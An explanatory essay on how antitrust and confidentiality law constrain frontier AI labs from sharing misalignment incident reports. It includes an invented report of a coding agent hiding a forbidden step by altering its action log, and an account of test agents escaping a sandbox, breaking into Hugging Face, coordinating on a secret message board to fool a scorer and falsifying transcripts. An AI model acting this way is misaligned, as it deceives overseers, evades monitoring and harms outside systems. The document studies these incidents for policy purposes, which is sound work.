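# Antitrust and confidentiality barriers to sharing AI safety incidents between labs

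## What a lab could tell its rivals after a misalignment incident

Frontier developers, or labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Labs test their models before release and use them for their own engineering, so they are often the first to see a model misbehave. What one lab learns could help the others avoid the same failure. But the labs are competitors, and competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) limits what competitors may tell one another. Trade-secret protection and contracts give each lab further reasons to keep its findings to itself. Labs, lawyers and legislators have proposed several ways around these obstacles, including an industry forum, government intermediaries and an exemption from the antitrust laws.

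### Incidents, near misses and the interest of other labs

A misalignment incident is an event in which an AI model pursues something its developer did not intend. The model may deceive the people who oversee it, evade a safeguard or exceed its authority. In misuse, by contrast, a person directs the model to do harm and it complies. A near miss is a misalignment incident that someone caught before it did harm. Whether an incident is a near miss depends on what one counts as harm (a crashed server inside the lab is a borderline case), but the distinction hardly matters for learning from incidents, since the same flaw in training can cause a near miss or a disaster. It matters in practice because a near miss has no victim, so there may be nobody outside the lab who knows that it happened.

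*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists the disclosure of incidents and near misses among the forms of cooperation that could make frontier AI safer, because it lets labs learn from one another's failures. Those lessons can apply across labs because they train models by broadly similar methods, including reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and a grading program rewards some of the results. A model can learn to collect the reward in a way its designers never meant to allow, which researchers call reward hacking. If a flawed grader has led one lab's model to cheat, a lab with a similar grader has reason to check its own model for the same behavior.

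Labs also run the same public tests and hire outside firms to build test environments. If two labs use the same firm, a fault in one environment can cause both labs' models to go wrong.

One lab has already acted on such a disclosure from a rival. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents and found three. All three involved an environment from the outside evaluator Irregular that a misunderstanding had left connected to the internet. OpenAI had published only preliminary findings by then, but they were enough for Anthropic to know what to look for.

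### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities that people often conflate when discussing AI incidents. These activities have different purposes and face different legal obstacles. The Forum is an industry-funded non-profit through which six large AI companies share some safety and security information under a voluntary agreement from March 2025.

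In the Forum's scheme, information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It doesn't require a triggering event. Participants both give and receive information to prevent future problems.

Incident reporting is a company's formal, one-way notice to a public authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. The company sends it within a set period after the incident, usually because a law or an agreement requires it.

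Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it. The lab's own technical, legal and security teams lead it as the incident unfolds, with outside forensic consultants or a government agency if necessary.

A single incident can call for response, reporting and sharing. A lab that catches a model tampering with its logs will stop the model, notify a regulator if the incident meets the legal threshold, and perhaps tell other labs what to check. Competition law mainly affects sharing, because it is the only one of the three that passes information between competitors.

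Many near misses will fall below any threshold for mandatory reporting, and the Forum holds that voluntary sharing generally suits them better. It also warns against drawing reporting duties too broadly, because a company that could become subject to such duties by taking part in a sharing forum "will rationally limit" what it contributes. The Forum's members would bear these duties, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow. The argument is still plausible, but accepting it means that most near misses will reach other labs only when the lab concerned chooses to share them. The Forum writes that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

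### A sample incident report

The table shows an entirely invented incident report to illustrate the kind of information those fears concern. In it, an internal coding agent (a model that writes and runs software for the lab's own staff) tampers with the record of its own actions. The lab catches it before any harm results, so the event is a near miss. The lab wrote the report for its own files, without other readers in mind.

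| Field | Content (invented) |
|---|---|
| 1. What the model did | The agent took a step that its instructions forbade, then altered the record of its actions so that the step no longer appeared. |
| 2. Model and training stage | An unreleased model in the last weeks of reinforcement learning. |
| 3. Capability scores | 81% on the lab's internal coding test, against 64% for the model it now sells. |
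| 4. Task, environment and vendor | A software-repair exercise in a test environment rented from a named vendor, which also serves other labs. |
| 5. Suspected cause in training | The grading program rewarded finished work with a clean record and never compared the record with what had happened. |
| 6. How it was caught | An engineer noticed that the agent's record did not match a separate log. |
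| 7. Which safeguard failed | An automated monitor, which read only the record that the agent could change. |
| 8. The fix and its cost | A record that the agent cannot change, and more training with a corrected grader: six weeks and $12 million of computing. |
| 9. Effect on the release date | The launch moves from March 2 to April 13. |
| 10. Customers affected | Two named companies had early access to a previous version. The lab found no tampering in their work. |

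A safety team at another lab would probably look first at the suspected cause, how the incident was detected and which safeguard failed (fields 5 to 7). It could use these to check whether its own grader has the same blind spot and whether its own monitor relies on a record that the agent can change. The vendor's name (field 4) is useful only if both labs use that vendor, which the second lab cannot tell without the name. On its own, the description of the act (field 1) is only a warning, but a warning can start a search, as it did at Anthropic.

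The new launch date and the customers' names (fields 9 and 10) would do almost nothing to help rivals prevent a similar incident, but they would be useful to rivals' sales departments. A competitor that knows a strong product will arrive six weeks late can time its own launch to match, or may feel less pressure to cut its prices in the meantime.

Other fields are harder to sort. A safety team has good reason to ask for the capability scores (field 3), which would help it judge how strong a model has to be before the behavior appears and whether its own next model will be that strong. But the scores also reveal how good an unreleased product is. Similarly, the cost of the fix (field 8) would help a lab decide whether to make the same repair, but it also reveals something about a competitor's costs. The lab could give less precise answers for both, describing the model as "stronger than any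 model the lab now sells" and the fix as "within the means of any large lab." Rivals would still get most of the warning, but they would lose some of the engineering detail. The training stage and the suspected cause (fields 2 and 5) reveal little about prices or launch plans but a good deal about how the lab builds its models, which it may have spent heavily to learn.

The lab therefore cannot cleanly separate the safety information in the report from the business information. It can leave out the launch date and the customers without making anyone less safe, but most other deletions would remove something useful to the recipient.

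### Private sharing and publication: the Hugging Face incident

The lab must also decide who can read the report. If it publishes, every lab can learn from the case, including labs outside any private circle, and outside researchers can criticize the account. But attackers, customers and plaintiffs' lawyers can read it too, which is a reason to publish less. If the lab shares the report privately, it can give a few recipients more detail, and sooner, and can set conditions on what they do with it. However, nobody else can check what it told them, and competition authorities watch for private exchanges among competitors.

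The fullest recent example of publication concerns a break-in at Hugging Face, which runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of test problems called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of several models in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. Agents running on those models got out, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems.

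Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the incident. On July 16, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out an intrusion and that it had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and a day later its staff connected the activity with the intrusion and told Hugging Face. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that its models were responsible.

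Further details came out over the next five weeks. On July 28, OpenAI added that one of the models was an internal research prototype it had never planned to release, and that during the incident its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem in late July. On August 5, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that the agents had coordinated the attack through a secret message board (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On August 26, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, and the independent research organizations METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis of the agents' behavior.

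The delay allowed a better account of the incident. In July OpenAI had written that the models broke in to obtain the solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. A rival that relied only on the July statement would have been warned early but would have misunderstood the agents' motive. The investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, some 700 of which joined the attack. They also found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, which is the kind of act the sample report describes, though every case they saw was a small-scale test.

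OpenAI's disclosures covered only some of the sample report's ten fields in detail. The company described the agents' actions at length and named both the test and the outside software that the agents exploited. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it reported that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. Unsolvable problems made the cheating worse. Of the problems that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from a group of 198, out of 898, for which no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. OpenAI also admitted that the monitors it used on many training runs, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, had not been running on these tests.

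OpenAI disclosed less about the model and its costs. It described the prototype as "comparable in scale" to GPT‑5.6 Sol, a model it already sold, and wrote that its remedial work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Citing intellectual property, it had METR remove some context on how OpenAI had trained and used the prototype. For the same reason, it limited the published analysis to thirty verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version that METR gave OpenAI. Forlini observed that OpenAI's own report also omitted the prompt its researchers had given the agents. METR did state that, apart from the redactions it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

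Outsiders could check only part of this. Three unpaid investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. Their terms excluded the origin of the behavior in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the planned remedies. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they also did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. Readers therefore depend largely on OpenAI's own account of the suspected cause, the failed safeguard and the fix, which are among the things a rival most needs to know. METR also disclosed that the investigators knew a harsh report might deter labs from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

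The events before the break-in at Hugging Face are more relevant to near misses. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop. The public heard of all this only in August. Other labs could have used the information sooner, since improvised message boards have also turned up in incidents with other companies' agents, according to METR. The law was not to blame for the silence of those weeks. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the leaders responsible for detection and response had not grasped what the message board meant, and a lab cannot share an incident it has not recognized.

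By the time OpenAI understood the intrusion, Hugging Face had already announced it. This case does not show whether OpenAI would have published as much about an escape that harmed nobody.

A lab that has recognized a near miss and is willing to talk about it still faces two barriers, competition law and confidentiality. Competition law prohibits some exchanges of business information between rivals, and, as Felstead argues, uncertainty about which ones can deter a lab even from an exchange that would probably be lawful. The details that would make a warning useful may also be trade secrets or be covered by contracts with vendors and customers, so sharing them could mean losing a valuable secret or breaking a contract.

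## How US antitrust law judges information exchange between competitors

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US statute on agreements between competitors. Section 1 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints, because almost any contract restrains trade in some way. Anyone who sues labs under Section 1 over a shared incident report must therefore prove that the labs had an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

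The first element, an agreement, is usually easy to establish. Rivals who exchange information must have some understanding that they will do so, and the law professor Peter Carstensen (2020) points out that this understanding is enough. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement of March 2025 would also satisfy the element. But a lab that publishes an incident on its own initiative, as OpenAI did after the break-in at Hugging Face, has made no agreement with its rivals. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, makes the same point about a lab that stops work on a model entirely by its own choice. Publication therefore carries little risk under Section 1, and the risk lies mainly in private sharing, where labs can go into more detail.

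Courts judge agreements between competitors by one of two standards. Under the per se rule, courts condemn an agreement without examining its effects or hearing a justification, because agreements of its kind are so reliably harmful. This rule normally applies when competitors fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harms to competition against the benefits. Either standard can apply to an exchange of information, depending on what the plaintiff claims the competitors did with the information.

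### An exchange as evidence and as a violation in itself

In *Todd v. Exxon Corp*, Sotomayor (2001), then a federal appeals judge, distinguished two kinds of claim. In the first, the plaintiff alleges that competitors secretly agreed to fix prices and offers their exchange of information as evidence. In the second, the plaintiff alleges no agreement on prices and challenges the exchange itself.

Suppose two labs exchange reports like the sample, including costs and launch dates, and a month later both raise their prices by the same amount. A plaintiff could cite the reports as evidence that the labs agreed on the increase. If the court infers such an agreement, it will apply the per se rule to the price-fixing, and the labs will not be able to defend themselves by showing that the reports also made their models safer. However, a US government note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Information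 Exchanges Between Competitors Under Competition Law* (2010) cites a 1990 appeals ruling on the petroleum industry, which held that exchanges of price information supported an inference of conspiracy but did not prove one.

When the plaintiff challenges the exchange itself, the court uses the rule of reason. The Supreme Court settled this in 1975, after decades of uncertainty, by holding that spreading price information is not a per se violation. Government agencies have seldom brought such cases, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement In Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). This second kind of claim is still the one that labs with honest motives have to think about, because they could lose without having meant to collude. According to the OECD note, the Supreme Court has gradually shifted its emphasis from the purpose of an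 exchange to its likely effect.

### How the leading cases came out

The early cases concerned trade associations that collected figures from their members. In 1921 the Supreme Court ruled against hardwood producers who had exchanged detailed reports while prices rose steeply. It reasoned that companies that were really competing would not keep telling their rivals "the minutest details" of their business. Four years later, in *Maple Flooring*, the Court allowed an exchange among makers of wood flooring. Their association published averages drawn from past sales, which 90 to 95% of the members' buyers read. Prices had not become uniform, and the figures had a legitimate use in quoting delivered prices. The Court reasoned that competition does not become less free merely because companies act on better knowledge.

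In *Container Corporation* (1969), the Court reached the opposite result. Cardboard box makers asked rivals for the latest price they had charged or quoted, and each gave the information expecting the same in return. The exchanges were irregular, and the companies had no agreement to stick to any price, but the Court found that the exchanges had stabilized prices. A few sellers dominated the industry, their boxes were much alike, and customers bought about as many boxes whatever the price. In such a market, a company gains little from a price cut that its rivals will see and match.

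In *US Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most in judging an exchange. It added that exchanging data can sometimes make a market more competitive, but that exchanges of current prices pose the greatest danger to competition.

*Todd v. Exxon* applied this framework to pay. Fourteen oil and petrochemical companies, with 80 to 90% of the industry's revenues, allegedly used surveys to compare what they paid their professional staff. A consulting firm compiled the answers, and a company could obtain figures drawn from as few as three rivals. The companies' personnel managers also met at least three times a year and discussed future salary budgets. A trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeals panel that included Sotomayor revived it. The panel had to assume that the allegations were true, so the ruling establishes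 only that such an exchange can be unlawful, even if the information doesn't concern product prices and passes through a consultant.

Based on these cases, a court would ask whether the market is concentrated, whether the data exchanged between labs are current, whether they identify individual companies, and whether customers can see them too.

The labs are in a weak position on market concentration because so few companies train frontier models. A defendant lab could argue for a wider market. In *Todd*, the companies' share would have dropped substantially if the market had included employers outside the oil industry. The labs' combined share would also drop if the market included every cheaper or freely downloadable model that a customer might use instead. The lab could also argue that AI models differ from one another far more than cardboard boxes do, and improve so quickly that rivals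 would struggle to hold prices steady. Neither argument is certain to succeed, so a cautious lawyer would assume the market is concentrated and focus on the information being exchanged.

### Agri Stats and exchanges through a third party

The most recent test of these rules is the lawsuit that the Department of Justice filed in September 2023, later joined by six states, against Agri Stats, an Indiana company. Agri Stats took data directly from the accounting systems of the largest US chicken, pork and turkey processors, audited it, and sold it back to them in reports that compared each processor with its rivals. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), some reports contained prices only 6 to 13 days old, and some product categories covered as few as two processors. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to grocery chains, restaurants or farmers.

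The Department argued that such an exchange makes a market more "observable", meaning each company can see what its rivals are doing. A company may never cut its prices if it expects rivals to notice and match the cut. Companies that are already colluding can use the data to detect one that breaks the agreement. The Department's economist estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% after pork processors stopped taking part, and turkey prices by up to 13.6% after turkey processors did. Agri Stats replied that there was no empirical evidence of price increases across the market. The judge refused to decide the case in Agri Stats's favor before trial, and the parties then settled without any admission, so no court has ruled on the estimates.

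The parties filed the settlement on May 7, 2026, and the court had given it final approval by September 11, as Clough (2026) reported in *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement*. Its main terms are these:

- Agri Stats must stop selling its sales reports and may not pass non-public prices between processors.
- It may report most production, cost and labor data only as industry averages, without naming the participants or ranking them.
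- The data must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days old if they reflect a decision about production.
- Most of the statistics must combine data from at least three processors, none of which supplies more than 70%.
- Buyers of meat must be able to purchase most of the reports on reasonable terms.
- A monitor will check compliance for seven years.

Agri Stats also agreed to pay the states $350,000. The advocacy group Economic Liberties objects that the company's consultants can keep meeting competing processors, restricted only by an unenforceable promise not to advise them on prices. The terms bind only Agri Stats, but the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Crying Fowl* (2026), calls them the Department's most detailed account so far of the limits of lawful comparison.

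Lawyers call an arrangement like this hub and spoke, with the third party as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. To hold the competitors liable for conspiring with one another, a plaintiff generally must also show a rim, meaning an understanding among the competitors themselves. Separate contracts with the same supplier are not enough. The government's complaint, printed in the Federal Register in *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), gives examples of evidence of a rim. It alleges that processors had to contribute complete data to receive any, that some joined only on condition that their rivals did, and that Agri Stats won over Tyson by promising to bring in two other pork producers.

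AI has many potential hubs, since outside evaluators and vendors of test environments serve several labs at once. If an evaluator carelessly told one lab about another's launch date, there would be no rim, meaning no agreement among the labs themselves. There probably would be one if the labs had all joined a sharing scheme because the others were joining. Such schemes often require reciprocity to stop members from taking warnings without giving any. Even if a plaintiff proves there was a rim, it must still show that the agreement harmed competition, which depends on what the reports contain.

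An intermediary can lower the antitrust risk of an exchange by removing sensitive details, and the OECD note treats a direct exchange as more dangerous than an indirect one. But an intermediary can also raise the risk by verifying the information. The Department of Justice lists reliability among the features that make an exchange harmful, because competitors act with more confidence on figures that a trusted third party has audited. A safety team would also want an incident report checked so that it could act on the report with confidence. Verifying facts about a faulty grader does not harm competition, but verifying a launch date makes it more useful to a rival's sales staff.

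### Treble damages and the range of possible plaintiffs

Anyone injured by a violation can sue in federal court for three times the damages, plus legal costs. State attorneys general can also sue on behalf of their residents, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that a federal decision not to pursue a case does not bind the states. A lab could therefore be sued even if the federal agencies approved its conduct. In comments on the agencies' 2026 inquiry into new guidance, the attorneys general of eleven states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

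In the meat industry, lawsuits by private plaintiffs led Agri Stats to suspend its turkey and pork reports in late 2019, almost four years before the Department filed its own suit. One group of pork buyers ended its case against the company in September 2026 after nearly a decade of litigation, according to Vickers (2026) in *Agri Stats settlement ends direct purchasers’ US pork price-fixing claims*. Turkey buyers obtained about $90 million in settlements involving six producers, as PYMNTS reported in *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026).

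These cases make general counsels nervous, but they concerned prices and output. A customer who sued two labs for exchanging a description of a faulty grader would have to show that the exchange had cost the customer money, for example by raising prices, and it's hard to see how it could. Since *Todd*, the Supreme Court has also made weakly supported claims easier to dismiss by requiring plaintiffs, in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), to state facts that make the alleged agreement plausible. A report that included launch dates and costs would give the plaintiff much stronger facts to cite, and the labs might spend years in litigation even if they eventually won.

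### The guidance that the agencies withdrew

Until 2023, companies could reduce this uncertainty by following conditions that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission published. The agencies' 1996 statements on health care contained a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and costs. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the agencies would not challenge a survey if a third party managed it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five providers, none of which accounted for more than 25% of the figure. The results also had to be combined so that nobody could work out an individual provider's prices. Companies in other industries often relied on the same conditions. The Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, when an official described them as outdated, and the Commission withdrew them the same year.

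The agencies' broader 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors included a safety zone for collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. A separate zone protected research collaborations if at least three other independent groups had the means and the incentive to do comparable research. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se. The agencies withdrew these guidelines in December 2024.

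The withdrawals had a limited effect on the labs. Neither changed the Sherman Act or the court decisions, and the safety zones had never bound private plaintiffs or the states. The zones' conditions also suited incident reports poorly. An incident usually happens at one lab, so it can't be averaged across five companies, and a warning delayed by three months may be useless. The leading labs together would almost certainly have exceeded 20% of any market limited to frontier models. The research zone might have helped two labs that shared safety findings while at least three others worked independently, but not a forum that included nearly all the labs.

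The explanations around those zones were the more useful part of the 2000 guidelines in practice. The agencies wrote that current data were riskier than old data, that individual figures were riskier than averages, and that research partners might need to share know-how. Lawyers can still find these ideas in the cases and in the Agri Stats papers, but they can no longer cite a policy statement that the agencies stand behind. The Agri Stats limits are a poor replacement because they come with a monitor and a duty to sell to the public, although they are looser than the health-care conditions in some respects, requiring three companies rather than five and an average age of 45 days rather than three months.

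### Why safety is a weak defense and product quality a better one

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a defense similar to the one a lab accused of restraining trade would likely raise, that it was trying to prevent a disaster. The society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that the engineers could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition in their field was too dangerous, because Congress had decided that competition produces better results.

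The ruling leaves labs free to argue that an exchange improves competition, since that argument does not require a court to believe that competition is harmful. Under the rule of reason, a benefit counts if it reaches customers through the market, as better products do. The US government's note to the OECD cites official letters that approved exchanges partly because they would improve product quality, including one from 2010 to Rx-360, a pharmaceutical consortium. A lab could say that customers want coding agents that do not falsify their records, that the warning lets several labs build such agents sooner, and that the labs will still compete to sell them.

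A court that counts only benefits to competition might give little weight to some of the most serious benefits of sharing warnings, because the people protected may have no connection with the market in question. Hugging Face, for example, was not buying anything from OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient toward AI labs because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders, but he would not rely on it. The problem is manageable for incident reports, since nearly every fix that protects a bystander also makes the product more reliable for its buyers.

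Judges may also come to demand more proof of such benefits. In *Horizontal Price Exchanges*, Harrington and Leslie reviewed the decisions on private exchanges of prices and found that many claims of benefits had little economic theory or evidence behind them. Their criticism concerns prices, and sharing a technical fault is much easier to justify. A lab would still benefit from recording which faults its rivals found because of a warning. It could then show a judge results like the three incidents Anthropic found when it searched its test runs after OpenAI's disclosure.

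### Closed membership and Project Glasswing

A sharing arrangement can also raise antitrust concerns by excluding some companies. Madhavi Singh makes this argument about Project Glasswing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos model publicly because attackers could use it to find security flaws. Instead, it gave access to a consortium of more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike. Members were to use the model only for finding and fixing flaws, and were to share what they learned.

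Singh argues that the consortium might amount to a concerted refusal to deal, or group boycott, in which competitors agree not to do business with someone. Google can use Mythos to secure its browser, but makers of rival browsers cannot. CrowdStrike gains an advantage over smaller security firms. OpenAI and Meta are outside the consortium, and Singh finds it unclear how anyone decided which companies operated critical infrastructure. She adds that a group boycott can be illegal per se.

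The commercial disadvantage to outsiders is real, but it does not establish a boycott. By Singh's own account, Anthropic withheld its model from the public and formed the consortium, and a company may normally choose its own customers. The Supreme Court held in *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998) that the per se rule for boycotts covers only agreements between direct competitors. A plaintiff would need evidence that, for example, Google had agreed with other members to keep a rival browser out, and Singh offers none. Even where competitors jointly exclude someone, the Court's 1985 decision in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* generally limits the per se rule to groups with market power or exclusive control of something that rivals need in order to compete. This gives Singh's argument some support, because rivals might need access to Mythos in order to compete if it is as far ahead as Anthropic claimed.

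Her argument is stronger under the rule of reason, and it applies more directly to a club of labs that share incident reports, because the members are direct competitors who decide together whom to admit. An excluded small lab that never hears of a dangerous flaw could end up selling a worse product and have grounds to complain. The club would be easier to defend if it published its membership criteria and sent urgent warnings to labs outside it.

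When the Agri Stats case settled, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called it "a significant red flag that competition is being harmed" when companies share information with their closest competitors but withhold it from the broader market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant*. Private incident sharing between labs fits that description because it leaves out customers. The labs can answer that publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers, a risk that publishing chicken prices does not carry. But a business negotiating to buy a coding agent would want to know that the agent falsifies records, and might pay less if it knew. Once the flaw is fixed, the concern about attackers no longer applies, so labs that still kept the incident private would be harder to defend.

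### The sample report, field by field

None of the leading cases concerned a safety failure, so one can only estimate how a court would treat the sample report. The table assumes the lab sends the report privately to a few direct competitors before the launch.

| Field | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the model did | Low | Describes a fault and reveals no prices or plans. |
| 2. Model and training stage | Medium | "Last weeks" of training suggests that a launch is near. |
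| 3. Capability scores | Medium to high | Reveal the strength of an unreleased product. |
| 4. Task, environment and vendor | Low | Risky only if the labs decide together to drop the vendor. |
| 5. Suspected cause in training | Low | Technical, though rivals can copy what the lab learned. |
| 6. How it was caught | Low | Helps rivals to find the same fault. |
| 7. Which safeguard failed | Low | Helps rivals to repair their own safeguards. |
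| 8. The fix and its cost | Low for the fix, high for the cost | $12 million is a current, company-specific cost. |
| 9. Effect on the release date | High | Reveals a future business decision. |
| 10. Customers affected | High | Could help rivals to target customers or divide them up. |

The cost, the release date and the customers' names are the kinds of information that have worried courts and agencies for a century. They are current, they concern a single company, and no customer can see them. The release date is the most worrying of the three, and deleting field 9 would not hide it. According to field 8, the fix takes six weeks, so a competitor that already expected a launch in early March could work out the new date. Field 2 contains a similar clue. The lab's lawyer therefore has to consider what a rival could infer from the report as a whole.

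The capability scores are harder to classify. The OECD note lists new product development among the subjects where extensive exchanges are more likely to harm competition. A rival that knows the next model will score 81% on a coding test can judge how hard it has to compete. But one score in one report is far from extensive, and a safety team can often manage with a vaguer description. The lab could also avoid much of the problem by sending the technical warning at once and the scores after the launch, when the launch date is public and the model's abilities are easy to measure.

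Removing the lab's name would help less than in a large industry, because an informed reader could probably guess which of half a dozen labs was about to launch a new coding model.

Each lab may read the warning and cancel its own contract with the vendor. But if the labs agree to cancel together, this would be close to the group boycott that Singh describes, and the vendor would have a reason to sue.

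One reasonable objection to sharing even the low-risk fields is the Department of Justice's warning that companies may invest less in better methods if rivals can quickly copy them. A lab that spends $12 million on a tamper-proof record gains no lead if everyone has one the next month. This objection is strongest for the detailed design of the fix and much weaker for the warning, because a lab does not usually set out to discover that its own grader is faulty, and it has to repair the fault whether or not others hear of it. A report limited to fields 1 and 4 to 7, with an outline of the fix, should therefore pass the rule of reason fairly easily.

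The result could change if the labs also agreed on how to respond to the warning. Suppose a second lab reads it, finds the same flaw and postpones its own launch. Both products are late, but each lab made its own decision, and their only agreement was to share a technical fact. If the two labs instead promise each other that neither will launch until both have fixed the flaw, they have agreed to limit output, which courts ordinarily condemn per se. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws a similar line between sharing technical threats and coordinating the pace of development or the timing of releases. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* was still asking its contributors whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation. An incident report does not raise that question if each lab decides for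 itself how to respond.

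## How European and British competition law treats the same exchange

Two American labs that exchange an incident report in California may also have to comply with European law. Hua and Belfield (2021) note in *AI & Antitrust* that EU competition law can reach any foreign company that has customers or activities in the EU or otherwise affects trade there. The leading American labs all sell in Europe.

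The main rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements and looser forms of coordination between companies whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. Article 101(3) exempts those that bring enough benefit. The European Commission, which enforces the rule alongside national authorities, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Customers can also sue, but only for their actual loss, not three times that amount.

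### Restrictions by object and by effect

An agreement restricts competition by object if agreements of its kind are so harmful by nature that an authority need not prove its effects. Price-fixing and agreed limits on output are standard examples. If the harm is less obvious, the authority must show that the agreement restricts competition by effect. To do so, it compares the market with how it would have been without the agreement, and must find a likely and appreciable loss in, for example, price competition, quality or innovation.

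The first category resembles the American per se rule but is wider. An American court judges an exchange of information, taken on its own, under the rule of reason, whereas in the EU the exchange can itself be a restriction by object. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors put an exchange in this category if the information is commercially sensitive and can remove uncertainty about the timing, extent and details of changes in the companies' market conduct. The companies can contest this by showing benefits that are specific to the exchange and large enough to raise a reasonable doubt about the harm. If they succeed, the authority must examine the exchange's effects.

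An exchange that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3):

- It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
- The companies cannot use it to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

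The companies have to prove that they meet the conditions. Hua and Belfield write that a restriction by object can qualify in theory but rarely does in practice.

Greater safety can satisfy the first condition. In 1994 the Commission exempted a joint venture between the glassmakers Asahi and Saint-Gobain partly because their new car glass would make driving safer. But the benefit has to arise in the market where the restriction occurs. A lab would therefore have a stronger case, as in an American court, if it argued that the exchange makes its product more reliable rather than that it protects bystanders.

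### Why a single meeting can be enough

On June 13, 2001, representatives of the Netherlands' five mobile network operators met and discussed, among other things, a cut in the standard commission they paid dealers for signing up subscribers. The cut was due around September 1. No sixth network was expected, because the state had issued no more licenses. The Dutch competition authority fined the operators, and a Dutch court hearing the appeal asked the European Court of Justice how to apply EU law.

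In *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009), the European Court of Justice applied the concept of a concerted practice, which is coordination short of an agreement, in which companies knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. A company may adapt to what it sees its rivals doing, but it must decide its own conduct independently. The Court held that a concerted practice has an anticompetitive object if it has the potential to harm competition. Actual harm matters only for the size of the fine and for damages. The Court applied this rule even though the mobile operators had discussed dealers' commissions rather than the prices subscribers paid.

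One meeting may be enough for a concerted practice, depending on the structure of the market. The European Court of Justice's *A single meeting between companies may constitute a concerted practice* (2009), a press release on the ruling, explains that a complex cartel may need regular meetings, but companies can coordinate on a single point in one meeting.

The Court also confirmed that if the companies stay active in the market after the meeting, courts presume that they took account of what they heard, unless the companies prove otherwise. Without this presumption, an authority would have to show how the information had influenced each company's private decisions. The presumption is hard to rebut, since a sales director who has learned that a rival's launch will slip by six weeks can hardly plan as if she did not know. It does no harm when the information is harmless, for example when a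 lab uses a rival's warning as intended, to repair its own grader.

The European Commission also applies the presumption to one-way disclosures. In the Commission's view, a lab that hears a rival's launch date in a meeting and says nothing has accepted the information. To protect itself, the lab must state clearly that it does not want the information, or report the disclosure to the authorities. If the date arrives by email, the lab may also be able to protect itself by showing that nobody opened the message.

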